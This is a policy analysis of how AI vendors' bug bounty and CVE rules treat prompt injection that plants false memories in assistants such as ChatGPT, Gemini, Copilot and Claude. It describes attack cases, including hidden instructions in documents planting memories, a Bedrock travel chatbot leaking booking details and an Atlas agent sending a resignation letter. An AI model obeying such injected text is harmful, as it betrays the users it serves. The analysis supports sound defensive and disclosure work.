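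That definition fits Google's objection that Rehberger's Gemini attack would not scale, but it doesn't explain why a false memory should count as misuse of a feature. Gemini's memory feature is meant to save what the user wants saved, and in Rehberger's attack somebody else chose the entries.

Google first published criteria for AI reports in October 2023. Dark Reading's *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products* set out these criteria, which put prompt injections in scope if they were invisible to the victim and changed the state of the victim's account. A planted memory fits the second condition well. It is less clear that Rehberger's attack met the first, since the conditional instruction appeared in Gemini's summary and Gemini displayed a notice when it saved the entries.

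Google (2023) also refused rewards for issues it already knew about, and delayed tool invocation was one of them. Google could have denied the researcher a reward on either ground, but it mentioned neither in its public statement.

In the first year of its AI bug bounty, Google received over 140 reports about its generative AI products and paid more than $50,000 for them, according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one in six reports, or roughly 23, led a product team to make a change. Google described this rate as similar to that of its wider bounty.

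The same post gives three reasons for excluding jailbreaks, and they apply unevenly to memory injection:

- **Jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session.** Memory injection affects someone other than the attacker, and it lasts beyond the session.
- **Google finds it hard to tell when two jailbreaks are duplicates.** This could also be a problem for memory reports, because two researchers may use different wording to reach the same memory tool. Google could treat them as one flaw in the tool.
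- **There may be infinitely many jailbreaks, so full mitigation may be impossible.** That is true of injected instructions in general, but a confirmation step before a memory write would work regardless of the wording, provided the user reads it.

Google also said its staff struggle to reproduce reports because, when an attack fails, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong or the behaviour occurs about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have only a 63% chance of producing the behaviour at least once.

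In October 2025, Google moved AI reports into a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program. By then the company had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. That is over eight times the first-year figure, though the two totals may not cover the same products.

Google's new AI bug bounty programme appears to exclude memory injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. Google calls these content-related issues and wants people to report them through its products' feedback functions, with details such as the model and the context.

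But SecurityWeek also lists attacks that Google does pay for, including modifying a victim's account or data and persistently manipulating a victim's AI environment. An outsider would usually need prompt injection to do either through Gemini. Google also defines an AI issue as one in which interaction with a generative AI system is an integral part of the flaw. Google therefore probably excludes prompt injection when the report concerns only what the model wrote, and pays when the injection has one of the listed effects.

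Google seems to use "context manipulation" to mean persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment, and a planted memory is a natural example. Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* lists the maximum reward for that category as $5,000.

A memory report might also qualify as a "rogue action", the category for changes to a victim's account or data. This category pays up to $20,000 for flagship products, including the Gemini apps, and multipliers for report quality and novelty can raise the payment to $30,000. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* adds that the change must have a clear security impact, a condition that would decide many memory cases. A false age stored in memory might not satisfy the panel, but a standing instruction that later caused Gemini to alter the user's files probably would.

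A single panel now considers both the security and abuse tables and awards the highest amount available, so the "abuse risk" label affects the reward much less than it did. The researcher still has to show which listed effect the attack had, and the two plausible categories differ by $15,000 before multipliers.

### Microsoft's and Anthropic's rules

Microsoft decides Copilot memory cases mainly by severity. To earn a bounty, a report must rate at least Moderate under Microsoft's published classifications. For a memory write, reaching that rating depends on whether Microsoft counts it as a "privileged action".

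Microsoft announced in *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI Bounty Program* (2025) that it was adding its severity classification for online services to the bounty. A report that gets no grade as an AI flaw might still get one as an ordinary flaw in an online service, although the rules don't cover what happens if the two classifications conflict.

Microsoft excludes prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone except the attacker. A planted memory plainly affects another user, so the remaining question is whether that effect is a security impact. In late 2024, Microsoft excluded injections that affected only the attacker's own decisions or produced content that only the attacker saw. Memory injection escaped that exclusion more easily because its effect on another user didn't have to count as a security impact.

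Another exclusion covers flaws "requiring extensive or unlikely user actions". Microsoft could apply it to an attack in which the user must open a prepared document and then give a particular reply. Applying it to Varonis's attack on Copilot would be hard to justify, because the user only asked for a summary of a web page.

The closest entry to memory injection in Microsoft's reward table is probably "Inference Manipulation". Microsoft pays $1,250 to $4,000 for a report of Important severity in this category, depending on the report's quality. In late 2024 the range was $4,000 to $12,000. The top payment for a Critical report has also fallen, from $30,000 to $8,000. Moderate reports, which earned nothing in late 2024, now earn $250 to $1,000.

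A researcher would do better under "Command Injection" or "Improper Access Control", each of which pays up to $10,000 for a flaw rated Important. This classification is plausible because Microsoft filed Rehberger's Copilot data-theft exploit under command injection in the CVE catalogue. If a report fits several categories, Microsoft pays only the highest award.

These rules apply to Copilot for personal accounts. Under the late 2024 version, reports about related online services went to a separate Microsoft 365 bounty, and Rehberger's reports about the workplace assistant probably belonged there. Under its Standard Award Policy, Microsoft may also pay for a report that is out of scope here.

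Anthropic's rules are less favourable to memory reports. Its main bounty is for "identifying vulnerabilities in our infrastructure and code". It excludes "Issues related to model content and responses", such as jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. The policy mentions neither prompt injection nor memory.

If a web page gets Claude to save a false memory, triage staff could focus on either the model's mistake or the change that Anthropic's software made to stored data. Cisco's attack on Claude Code would be easier to classify, because an ordinary script changed the memory files.

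Anthropic's separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably make a model break its rules whatever the user asks. Memory injection doesn't fit that description, so a memory report that Anthropic treats as a model problem would qualify for neither programme. The researcher could still email it to the address that Anthropic provides for safety issues.

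A report should have a better chance of being accepted if the attack also sends data out. Anthropic confirmed to Rehberger in October 2025 that data exfiltration flaws of the kind he had reported were in scope. The May 2026 policy doesn't state this explicitly, so a researcher has to know about Rehberger's case.

HackerOne, the platform for Anthropic's bounty, offers other companies a more generous template. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty* gives an example severity grid in which a prompt injection that changes another user's settings is High and earns $5,000. Poisoning the sources that an assistant searches, so that every user sees misleading content, is Critical and earns $7,000. A false memory about one person is closer to the changed setting, though the grid doesn't bind Anthropic.

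### 0DIN's price list

0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla, pays for reports of flaws in other companies' AI products. Researchers may be able to sell it a report that the vendor's own rules exclude.

Under 0DIN's *Program Scope*, the test for applications is whether a researcher can "achieve arbitrary read, write, or execute through the application". A "Write Violation" is an unauthorised change to data, including user content in other accounts, and pays $2,500 to $7,500. A planted memory seems to qualify as one, although 0DIN mentions memory by name only under "Read Violation", which covers attacks that reveal it and pays $1,000 to $5,000.

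0DIN offers more for changing a user's data than for reading it. Google's flagship tier does the same, with up to $20,000 for harmful changes and $15,000 for leaks. Yet vendors have generally dealt with leaks more urgently when handling memory reports. The top rewards for changes are presumably meant for attacks such as altering files or taking actions in a connected account, which are more dramatic than planting a false preference.

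0DIN's scope also varies by product. It covers applications including Copilot, the Atlas browser and Windsurf, but not the ordinary ChatGPT app. Gemini in Google Workspace is listed with the note "Prompt Injection : N/A", which seems to rule out memory-injection reports.

0DIN's *Program Scope* lists ChatGPT's models and pays $5,000 for "Content Manipulation", which it describes as "Injecting harmful or misleading elements into data the model consumes or produces". A false memory fits that description because ChatGPT reads stored memories before it answers. Reports of the same entry planted through Atlas and through ordinary ChatGPT could therefore fall into different price categories.

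### A false preference that works 40% of the time

A hypothetical case shows how much the rules differ. A researcher builds a web page that makes an assistant store a false preference for an airline when a user asks for a summary of the page. The attack works in 40% of attempts, each in a fresh conversation. No data leaves the user's account.

This report misses OpenAI's 50% threshold for third-party prompt injection. Yet a user may come across the same text more than once. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all three of three attempts fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, so the chance of at least one success is:

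1 − 0.6³ = 1 − 0.216 = 0.784

That is about 78%. Two attempts already raise the chance to 64%. The attacker needs only one success, because the false preference then stays in memory until someone removes it.

The calculation assumes that the outcome of each visit is independent of the others. If the attack always worked for the 40% of users whose settings allow it and never for the rest, three visits would be no more dangerous than one, and 40% would be the right figure. A researcher should therefore test several accounts as well as repeat the attack on one.

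OpenAI has a good practical reason for setting a threshold, since its staff can't act on behaviour they can't reproduce. But 50% is high for that purpose. An attack with a 40% success rate would work at least once in ten attempts more than 99% of the time. The threshold mainly excludes attacks that staff could reproduce by trying several times, and an attacker loses almost nothing when a web page fails on one visitor.

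OpenAI doesn't publish how many attempts it makes. If the test is short, a borderline report could pass or fail by luck. With ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 40% would still reach the 50% threshold in about 37% of tests, and one with a true rate of 60% would miss it in about 17%. With 100 attempts, the 40% attack would reach the threshold only about 3% of the time.

The 2026 threshold would probably have affected some of Rehberger's 2024 findings. OpenAI might accept a report of his attack through a Google document but reject reports of his attacks through web pages, which worked less reliably, even though the resulting memories would be equally false.

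The table applies each programme's rules to the airline case. The outcomes are interpretations, and no vendor has ruled on it.

| Programme | Main issue | Likely outcome | Possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety | The 50% threshold | Outside the prompt injection category; case-by-case reward possible | Up to $7,500 |
| OpenAI security | Security impact beyond prompts and responses | Disputed; OpenAI may move it to the safety programme | Up to $100,000 |
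| Google AI | Persistent manipulation of the victim's AI environment | Probably eligible | Up to $5,000 as context manipulation |
| Microsoft Copilot | Privileged action or mere influence on output | Eligible if Microsoft counts the write as an action | $1,250 to $4,000 as Important inference manipulation |
| Anthropic | Code flaw or model content | Probably excluded | Discretionary |
| 0DIN | Which product the researcher attacked | Eligible for some products | $2,500 to $7,500 for an application; $5,000 for a model |

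Of the vendors' rules, Google's fit this attack best because they directly describe the persistent effect, and published accounts of them mention no minimum success rate. Google's staff would still have to reproduce the attack and agree that a false airline preference was serious enough to reward.

Raising the attack's success rate to 60% would remove the clearest obstacle to acceptance at OpenAI, but OpenAI might still not count a false preference as a harmful action. The higher rate would make little difference at other vendors, except that their staff could reproduce the attack more easily.

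Adding a data leak would matter much more. Google's maximum reward would rise to $15,000, and Anthropic's October 2025 decision would support the report's eligibility. OpenAI's safety programme applies its threshold to leaks as well as harmful actions, so the combined attack would still miss it. But the researcher could show a directly verifiable security impact and ask OpenAI to consider the report under its security bounty instead.

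Vendors have discretion over all these outcomes. Microsoft reserves the right to reject a report it decides is out of scope, "even if otherwise eligible for a bounty". Anthropic decides at its sole discretion whether a vulnerability exists. Researchers can use the rules to help choose which effect to demonstrate, but they can't reliably predict the payment from them.

### The 264-vendor study

Most AI companies publish much less guidance than these programmes do. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reports that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their disclosure policies. The title quotes Google's abuse rules. A poster with the same title (Piao, Li and Woods, 2026) cites the study as a paper at that year's USENIX Security Symposium.

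The researchers took their vendors from product lists by the market analysis firm Gartner. They searched for each company's policy on its website, on bounty platforms and in the contact files that companies publish for security researchers. They found 168 documents, 48 of which mentioned AI vulnerabilities. They divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two researchers independently classified a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, which accounts for chance agreement.

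They then grouped the vendors into three postures:

| Posture | Vendors | Approach to AI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | Clarifies what it accepts, or at least provides a separate channel |
| Silent | 115 | Accepts vulnerability reports but doesn't address AI flaws |
| Restrictive | 103 | Has no reporting channel, or explicitly refuses AI reports |

"Restrictive" is a slightly misleading name, because only seven of those 103 vendors refused AI reports. The other 96 had no reporting channel that the researchers could find. Vendors whose policies don't mention AI vulnerabilities may still fix them. Cursor, which makes an AI programming assistant, had such a policy but had patched a prompt injection flaw that allowed an attacker to run code.

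Of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection, a small sample, ten (71%) put it in scope and four excluded it. Only three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks put them in scope. Vendors were most accepting when they described a flaw by its effect. All nine mentions of unauthorised data access and all eight mentions of authorisation were in scope.

This suggests that a researcher should report a planted memory as an unauthorised change to a user's data, and mention prompt injection as the method. One policy in the study accepts model flaws only when the output is "used to change the state of a victim's account or data", which closely fits a memory write. But Rehberger argued that his finding was about data integrity, and OpenAI still treated it as a model safety issue. Piao and colleagues also studied only the written policies, not how staff apply them.

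The reasons vendors gave for excluding AI flaws also appear in the memory cases. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the behaviour was expected. Five cited poor reproducibility, four cited low risk, and two cited the difficulty of patching a model. Only the last reason is specific to AI.

Of 33 bug bounties with public reward information for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most comparable flaws, and four paid less. None had a higher maximum reward for AI flaws than for traditional ones.

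The study's policy data runs to August 2025, so it predates both Google's dedicated AI programme and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. Some of the study's historical dates are also doubtful. It dates Asana's inclusion of prompt injection to both March and June 2020, although the term only came into use in 2022.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with about 320 incidents involving these vendors, taken from a public database of AI failures, and with papers from four security conferences. The abstract gives 260 papers, but the method section and the poster give 359. Vendors and academics concentrated on technical flaws, while the incidents more often involved the systems' output. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents, and misinformation another 15%.

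The researchers concluded that vendors had been slow to act, because 70% of the mentions of AI in disclosure policies dated from 2023 and 2024, compared with about 45% of the incidents and 46% of the papers. They acknowledge that the comparison is rough. The incident database relies on press coverage and public submissions, so it probably misses technical flaws that vendors fixed quietly. It is also unlikely to include a false memory that the user never noticed.

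## Who is responsible for prompt-injection risk that remains

Whatever a vendor calls a report, and whether or not it pays for it, some risk from injected instructions will remain. People who ask who is responsible for that risk may be asking any of four things:

- who must repair the flaw
- who must warn users about it
- who bears the loss if an attack succeeds
- who must record the flaw publicly, so that customers and researchers can look it up

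A vendor's triage label can settle who should fix a flaw and leave other responsibilities open. OpenAI did roughly that in May 2024 when it closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue". Its bounty rules send such problems to the researchers who improve the model. The label didn't determine whether OpenAI should warn users that a document could write to their memories, compensate them for any harm from a false entry, or publish a record of the flaw. In practice, Rehberger warned users and documented the flaw on his blog, and users bore any losses.

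Google's "abuse risk" label left even repair open, since the product team could still decide to fix the problem.

### What each party can control

| Party | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Train the model to resist injected instructions | Guarantee that it always will |
| The product's security team | Require confirmation before a memory write, restrict tools, block addresses, log changes | Tell whether each remembered fact is true |
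| Business customers | Turn features off, limit connected apps, add filters to assistants they build | Change how a vendor's own assistant saves memories |
| Users | Review and delete memories, read confirmation requests | Add a confirmation step that the product lacks |

The first two parties are often part of the same company. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's model and writes the software that saves its memories, so a ChatGPT user has little reason to care which team is responsible for a flaw. The distinction matters more when a business builds its own assistant on another company's model.

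Users have the weakest controls. They can review memories only after the assistant has saved them, and a planted preference for a hotel chain looks much like a real one. Only the vendor can require confirmation before the assistant saves a memory.

Business customers can do more, but they depend on the vendor for information. Microsoft's *Manage agentic memory safety* advises developers to log each time a memory is created, read, changed or deleted, along with where it came from, so that they can investigate and undo an attack. That is good advice, but Microsoft's own workplace Copilot fell short of it.

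It seems fair to give most of the responsibility for repair to whoever can apply a control that doesn't depend on the user's vigilance. For memory writes, that is usually the product's security team, even if a model error caused the bad write.

### The limits of repair

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams and social engineering. The statement appears in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which mostly covers how the company finds and fixes such attacks in its browser.

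OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, to teach a language model to attack the Atlas agent. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator returns the agent's likely reasoning and actions. The attacking model can then revise the injection and try again several times. In one resulting attack, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, and a malicious email in the inbox made it send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead.

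OpenAI then trained the agent to resist these attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and released the new version to all Atlas users. It gives no figures for how much less often the attacks now succeed. Still, OpenAI was finding particular injections in Atlas and shipping updates against them as security work, while accepting that others would follow. This is hard to reconcile with the statement in the bounty rules that model safety issues have no direct fix.

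OpenAI also leaves some precautions to users. It advises them to stay logged out of websites when they can, give the agent narrow instructions and read its confirmation requests carefully. The agent should ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as buying something or sending an email. OpenAI doesn't mention memory writes in this advice, though a similar confirmation step would suit them.

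Two weeks earlier, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, had explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why a complete fix may be impossible. The article compares the problem to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers can stop that attack with parameterised queries, which prevent the database from treating a visitor's input as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next piece of text from all the text before it. Developers can train a model to favour some instructions over others, or mark outside text as data, but the model doesn't enforce the boundary between instructions and data.

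He prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable", so organisations have to manage the risk that remains. If they can't tolerate that risk, they should perhaps not use a language model for the job.

His advice on tools applies directly to memory. Designers should assume an attacker can do the worst that direct access to a tool would allow, and should limit the damage with ordinary code. He likes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to edit a user's memories, so an assistant reading a stranger's document couldn't save memories without the user's approval.

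The rule would have to last as long as the stranger's text stayed in the conversation. Google's one-turn protection for Gemini was too short to stop Rehberger's delayed attack.

David C thanks Rehberger for discussions about the piece, so their views aren't entirely independent. But David C gives his reasoning in full, and OpenAI, as a vendor, reached much the same view of the limits.

### Whether an unsolved problem can be a vulnerability

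Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that experts regard the risks as "a feature not a bug". A vendor might find it convenient to go further and close a report about injected memories on the grounds that a problem nobody can fully solve is a known property of language models, not a vulnerability.

Neither OpenAI nor David C draws this conclusion. OpenAI calls prompt injection a "long-term AI security challenge", and David C repeatedly calls it a class of vulnerability. The conclusion also conflates a class of attacks with a particular flaw in a product, such as ChatGPT writing to memory without confirmation.

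OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams helps show who is responsible. Phishing will probably never end, and it would be odd to call it a vulnerability in email. But a browser that shows a bank's web address while displaying a criminal's page has a flaw that its maker should fix. A bank that lets a caller change a customer's address without any check also has a problem of its own, however persuasive the caller was.

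The comparison with phishing favours vendors in one respect. Some attacks succeed only because a person ignores clear warnings, and it would be unreasonable to blame the product for all of them. However, a phishing victim can learn from being deceived, whereas a memory injection attack manipulates the vendor's product, and the user may see nothing wrong.

Unsafe default settings are a closer comparison. A device that ships with the same password for every customer works as designed, and the owner can change the password, but security teams still treat the default as a flaw. The CVE Program's rules on defaults generally support this view. If saving memories from outside documents without asking the user is an insecure default, the vendor can't excuse it on the grounds that prompt injection has no general fix, because the vendor can change the default.

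Another CVE rule supports the same conclusion. It lets assigners recognise new vulnerabilities as circumstances and attitudes change, and gives the example of protocols that send data unencrypted, which people once accepted. Assigners could likewise come to treat automatic memory writes as a vulnerability.

The other rule covers products that are vulnerable because they rely on another product's functionality. If that functionality can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely must get its own identifier. If it can't, all the products must share one. An assigner could argue about which case describes an assistant built on a language model, but the flaw gets an identifier in either case.

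### Lockdown Mode and risk labels

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, to reduce the remaining risk for users (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). It limits or turns off many of ChatGPT's connections to the outside world, including live web access, images in responses, live connectors and Agent Mode. OpenAI first offered it on plans for organisations such as companies and schools, and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June.

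In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. This should stop some leaks that OpenAI's January 2026 link rule allows, such as text spelled out through requests to a set of published pages. Administrators can still allow particular apps and actions, which may let data leak in other ways.

The setting is much less clearly useful against false memories. OpenAI describes it as protection against data leaving ChatGPT and doesn't list memory among the restricted features. An uploaded document might therefore still plant a false medical history in ChatGPT's memory.

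Willison approves of the design because it relies on fixed controls that a clever prompt can't override. He also points out that the setting's existence implies that ChatGPT's defaults don't robustly protect other users against a determined attempt to steal data.

OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode. There is a reasonable argument for leaving it off by default, since ChatGPT would be much less useful without live web access, images or connectors. The argument is weaker for memory, where a confirmation step would take the user a few seconds and wouldn't disable any features.

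OpenAI warns users by putting "Elevated Risk" labels on certain network features in ChatGPT, Atlas and its coding assistant Codex. It plans to remove each label when it considers the risk sufficiently reduced. OpenAI argues that some users may be comfortable with these risks and should be able to decide for themselves.

It is fair to hold users responsible for the remaining risk if they understand the decision they are making. Someone who gives a coding assistant internet access after reading a clear warning has accepted some risk. Someone who uploads a PDF for a summary has had no such warning about memory, so it would be a stretch to say that they accepted the chance of a false entry. Contracts and consumer law largely decide who bears the loss, whatever label triage staff give the report.

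### Amazon Bedrock Agents

Responsibility is more divided when a business builds its own assistant. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined such a case in October 2025. In Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, Royce Lu and Jay Chen describe a travel chatbot they built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service that lets developers create assistants with memory. The attack went as follows:

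1. A user gave the chatbot a link to a travel guide that contained hidden instructions. The chatbot replied normally.
2. At the end of the session, the service had a model summarise the conversation for long-term memory. The hidden instructions ended up in the summary.
3. Days later, the user returned to book a trip. The service added the summary to the chatbot's instructions, and the chatbot booked the trip while also sending the booking details to an outside server.

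The chatbot showed the user no sign of the planted memory. The service wrote the summary automatically, whereas ChatGPT in 2024 called a tool to save an entry. ChatGPT's newer background memory is probably closer to the automatic design. Developers using Bedrock can keep such memories for up to 365 days.

Unit 42 described the attack as an example of the unsolved problem of prompt injection and stressed that it was "not a vulnerability in the Amazon Bedrock platform". Amazon welcomed the research but said developers could easily mitigate the risk by enabling existing features, particularly Bedrock Guardrails with its prompt-attack policy. Lu and Chen had left Guardrails off to represent a minimally protected chatbot.

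Amazon's position is quite strong. The developer chose to turn on memory, gave the chatbot a tool for reading websites and left an available protection off. Under the CVE rules, assigners should not normally treat a well-documented change from the default settings as a vulnerability, and turning on memory looks like such a change.

It is harder to judge how well the protection works, because Unit 42 accepts Amazon's claim but reports no test of the same attack with Guardrails on. Unit 42 also recommends Prisma AIRS, a filter that Palo Alto Networks sells. David C advises caution about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and a developer who enables a filter will still face some risk.

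The user of the travel chatbot has the least control and is probably the first to be harmed. They can't enable Guardrails, may not know that the chatbot runs on Amazon's service, and have no obvious way to see the summary. The travel company could warn them, but only if its developers understood the risk. "Shared responsibility" is accurate for Amazon and the travel company, but it leaves out the user whose data the chatbot leaked.

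AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also expects developers to check what goes into an agent's memory. Its guidance describes levels of maturity for managing that memory. At the lowest level, the system writes memories without validating them. At the next, it checks their type, length and format. A false sentence of normal length would pass those checks, so a developer would need to go well beyond that level to stop one.

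A later case is less favourable to Amazon. In April 2026, Unit 42 reported that a starter toolkit for Bedrock AgentCore, a newer Amazon service for running agents, automatically created permissions that posed a significant security risk. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, these permissions let any agent read and poison the memory of every other agent in the account. Amazon replied that the permissions "should never be used in a production system".

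Here Amazon's toolkit created the unsafe permissions, so the problem wasn't a developer leaving an optional protection off. A warning in the documentation helps, but developers often keep a toolkit's defaults, and Amazon could presumably have made those permissions narrower.

### Public records and EchoLeak

Vendors of hosted services long had little reason to record flaws publicly, because customers had nothing to install when a company repaired its own servers. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that a 2019 change to the CVE rules allowed a cloud flaw to receive an identifier if customers or peers had to act to resolve it, and that Microsoft followed that practice.

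Microsoft changed its policy in June 2024, a month after OpenAI closed Rehberger's first report. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft promised to assign identifiers to critical cloud vulnerabilities even when customers have nothing to do. It cited the new CVE rules, which recommend public disclosure and an identifier if a flaw could cause significant harm or if anyone other than the vendor needs to act or assess the risk. Google Cloud adopted a similar policy, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*, but a memory report that Google rated low would not qualify.

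EchoLeak was a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security reported in January 2025. According to SecurityWeek (June 2025), an attacker could make Copilot send out information from a user's organisation without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and told Fortune (2025) that the flaw had not affected customers.

Microsoft nonetheless published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. It called the flaw "AI command injection" and rated it critical, with a CVSS score of 9.3, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. GCVE's copy of the record has a dash for the affected version, presumably because customers of a hosted service don't choose a version.

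In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of leaks that researchers had already found in a dozen products. Yet MITRE had refused Schwartzman an identifier for a much smaller ChatGPT leak in 2024. The rules changed between the two cases, and a vendor chose to publish.

Microsoft could record and repair a prompt injection flaw while prompt injection in general remained unsolved, which shows that a flaw can count as a vulnerability without a complete cure. This is weaker support for recording a false memory by itself, because EchoLeak involved data theft, as did the Copilot flaw Rehberger reported that later received an identifier.

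On one criterion, though, injected memories have a better claim than EchoLeak. Microsoft's customers didn't need to do anything after the company fixed EchoLeak. If a vendor blocks a route for planting memories, entries that an attacker has already planted remain, and users need to look for them. Injected memories therefore seem to fall under the recommendation about flaws that require action by someone other than the vendor.

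Planted memories also expose a problem with the CVE tag "exclusively-hosted-service". In the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024), the tag means that all known affected products exist only as hosted services. Microsoft and Google Cloud use it to tell customers that they needn't act, but a customer with a planted memory would still have something to check, even though the service is hosted.

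A vendor can't veto a vulnerability identifier. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses to assign one or doesn't respond within 72 hours, the decision passes to a higher body. According to the workshop notes, the vendor can then only let someone else write the record and dispute it afterward. If the flaw isn't public, a researcher who disagrees with the vendor has to go through the dispute process.

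In late 2025, the programme was still working out how to apply this to AI products. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), a working group had drafted a playbook on when flaws such as prompt injection should get identifiers. It emphasised that most problems arise in applications that use AI models rather than in the models themselves. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes a similar position in its title.

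ChatGPT's memory tool is part of an application. The distinction between models and applications therefore supports a vulnerability record for the memory write, even if the vendor blames the model and nobody would issue a record for the model's general susceptibility to prompt injection.

MITRE's ATLAS and OWASP's guidance on AI agents also cover memory poisoning. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* describes ATLAS as a map of attackers' techniques and OWASP's LLM Top 10 as a list of risks specific to AI. Researchers can cite these sources to show that memory poisoning is a recognised attack, and developers can use them to plan tests.

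Neither entry requires a vendor to accept a report, fix a product, warn its users or request a CVE identifier. A vendor could agree with both entries and still maintain that its own product had no flaw.

The OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025) classifies OpenAI's December statement as an "AI Hazard", a circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD's monitor based the entry on news coverage. The entry alerts policymakers to the general risk, but ChatGPT users couldn't use it to find out whether a particular memory flaw can still be exploited.

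### Three explanations for the labels

Vendors have published very little about why they chose their labels. Three explanations fit at least part of the record, and more than one could be true.

The simplest explanation is that triage staff applied categories from older bounty rules. OpenAI's wording about model safety issues is older than ChatGPT's memory feature, and when Anthropic closed a report and quickly reversed the decision, it also looks as if someone had chosen a familiar category. This explanation fits Google less well, because by late 2024 it already had criteria written for AI reports. The old wording also doesn't fully excuse OpenAI, which could have updated its rules when it launched memory.

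Another possibility is that the labels mainly reflect which team handles a problem. The best evidence is OpenAI's March 2026 announcement that it may move reports between its safety and security bounties depending on "scope and ownership". "Model Safety Issue" may have meant little more than that the report belonged to the model team. Tenable's requests could have gone unanswered because nobody clearly owned the problem, or just because staff were busy. The main weakness of this explanation is that OpenAI described the arrangement almost two years after it closed Rehberger's report. A company can also transfer a report without closing it or denying that it concerns security.

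The third explanation is that vendors avoid admitting a flaw they can't completely fix. An open vulnerability brings questions from customers, pressure to set a deadline and more reports of the same kind. Microsoft published EchoLeak once it had a fix, and OpenAI treated Rehberger's second report as worth fixing after he demonstrated a leak that the company could close. Google has also said that it excludes jailbreaks from its bounty partly because they can't be fully mitigated.

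None of this shows that a vendor chose a label to avoid the burden. Publishing after a repair is normal in coordinated disclosure. OpenAI also publicly admitted in December 2025 that it doesn't expect a complete solution to prompt injection, which counts against the view that it was hiding this. This is speculation, but a general admission may harm a vendor less than a public record of one open flaw, because attackers and customers don't learn from it exactly what to look for.

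The explanation that the categories were inherited has the strongest documentary support, at least for OpenAI. Internal routing is also a plausible explanation and may be why the categories survived. The evidence for the third explanation is circumstantial, and the motives behind individual decisions are mostly undocumented.

### Proposals for a common reporting system

Some researchers want the choice of label to matter less. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI systems, with agreed rules for researchers. It also calls for AI companies to run broad disclosure programmes with legal protection for people who report in good faith, and for shared infrastructure to pass each report on to everyone it may affect.

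A shared reporting system would suit injected memories well. Rehberger found similar flaws in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Windsurf, and had to deal with each company separately. A shared system could have sent one description to all of them, and he wouldn't have needed to win an argument about whether the problem was safety, abuse or security before someone recorded it.

Palo Alto Networks made a related proposal in January 2026 for a dedicated centre where organisations would share information about threats to AI, according to Rootshell's *Modernizing Vulnerability Sharing for AI Threats* (2026). The company wants this because CVE records describe flaws in particular software components and fit some attacks on AI poorly. The company sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in such a centre. An exchange among organisations might also do little for individual users unless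 it published its findings.

The most practical objection to accepting reports of every kind of AI flaw is the workload. In the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July 2026* (2026), participants said that vulnerability work had increased sharply, that separating useful findings from noise took more effort, and that they would struggle to keep up the pace. Automation had helped only to a limited extent. Accepting every kind of AI flaw would bring in even more reports, including many about answers that are merely wrong.

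A standard form could save time by requiring the same evidence in every report. For a memory report, that might be the source of the injected text, the number of attempts, whether the user had to act and whether the entry remained in a new conversation. Somebody would still have to read the reports, and it is unclear who would pay for that.

If a vendor has no complete fix, a shared record might help attackers before it helps users. But the record doesn't need to include a working attack. An entry could say, "A shared document can add memories without asking." Users would then know what to check, and attackers would learn little that wasn't already on Rehberger's blog.

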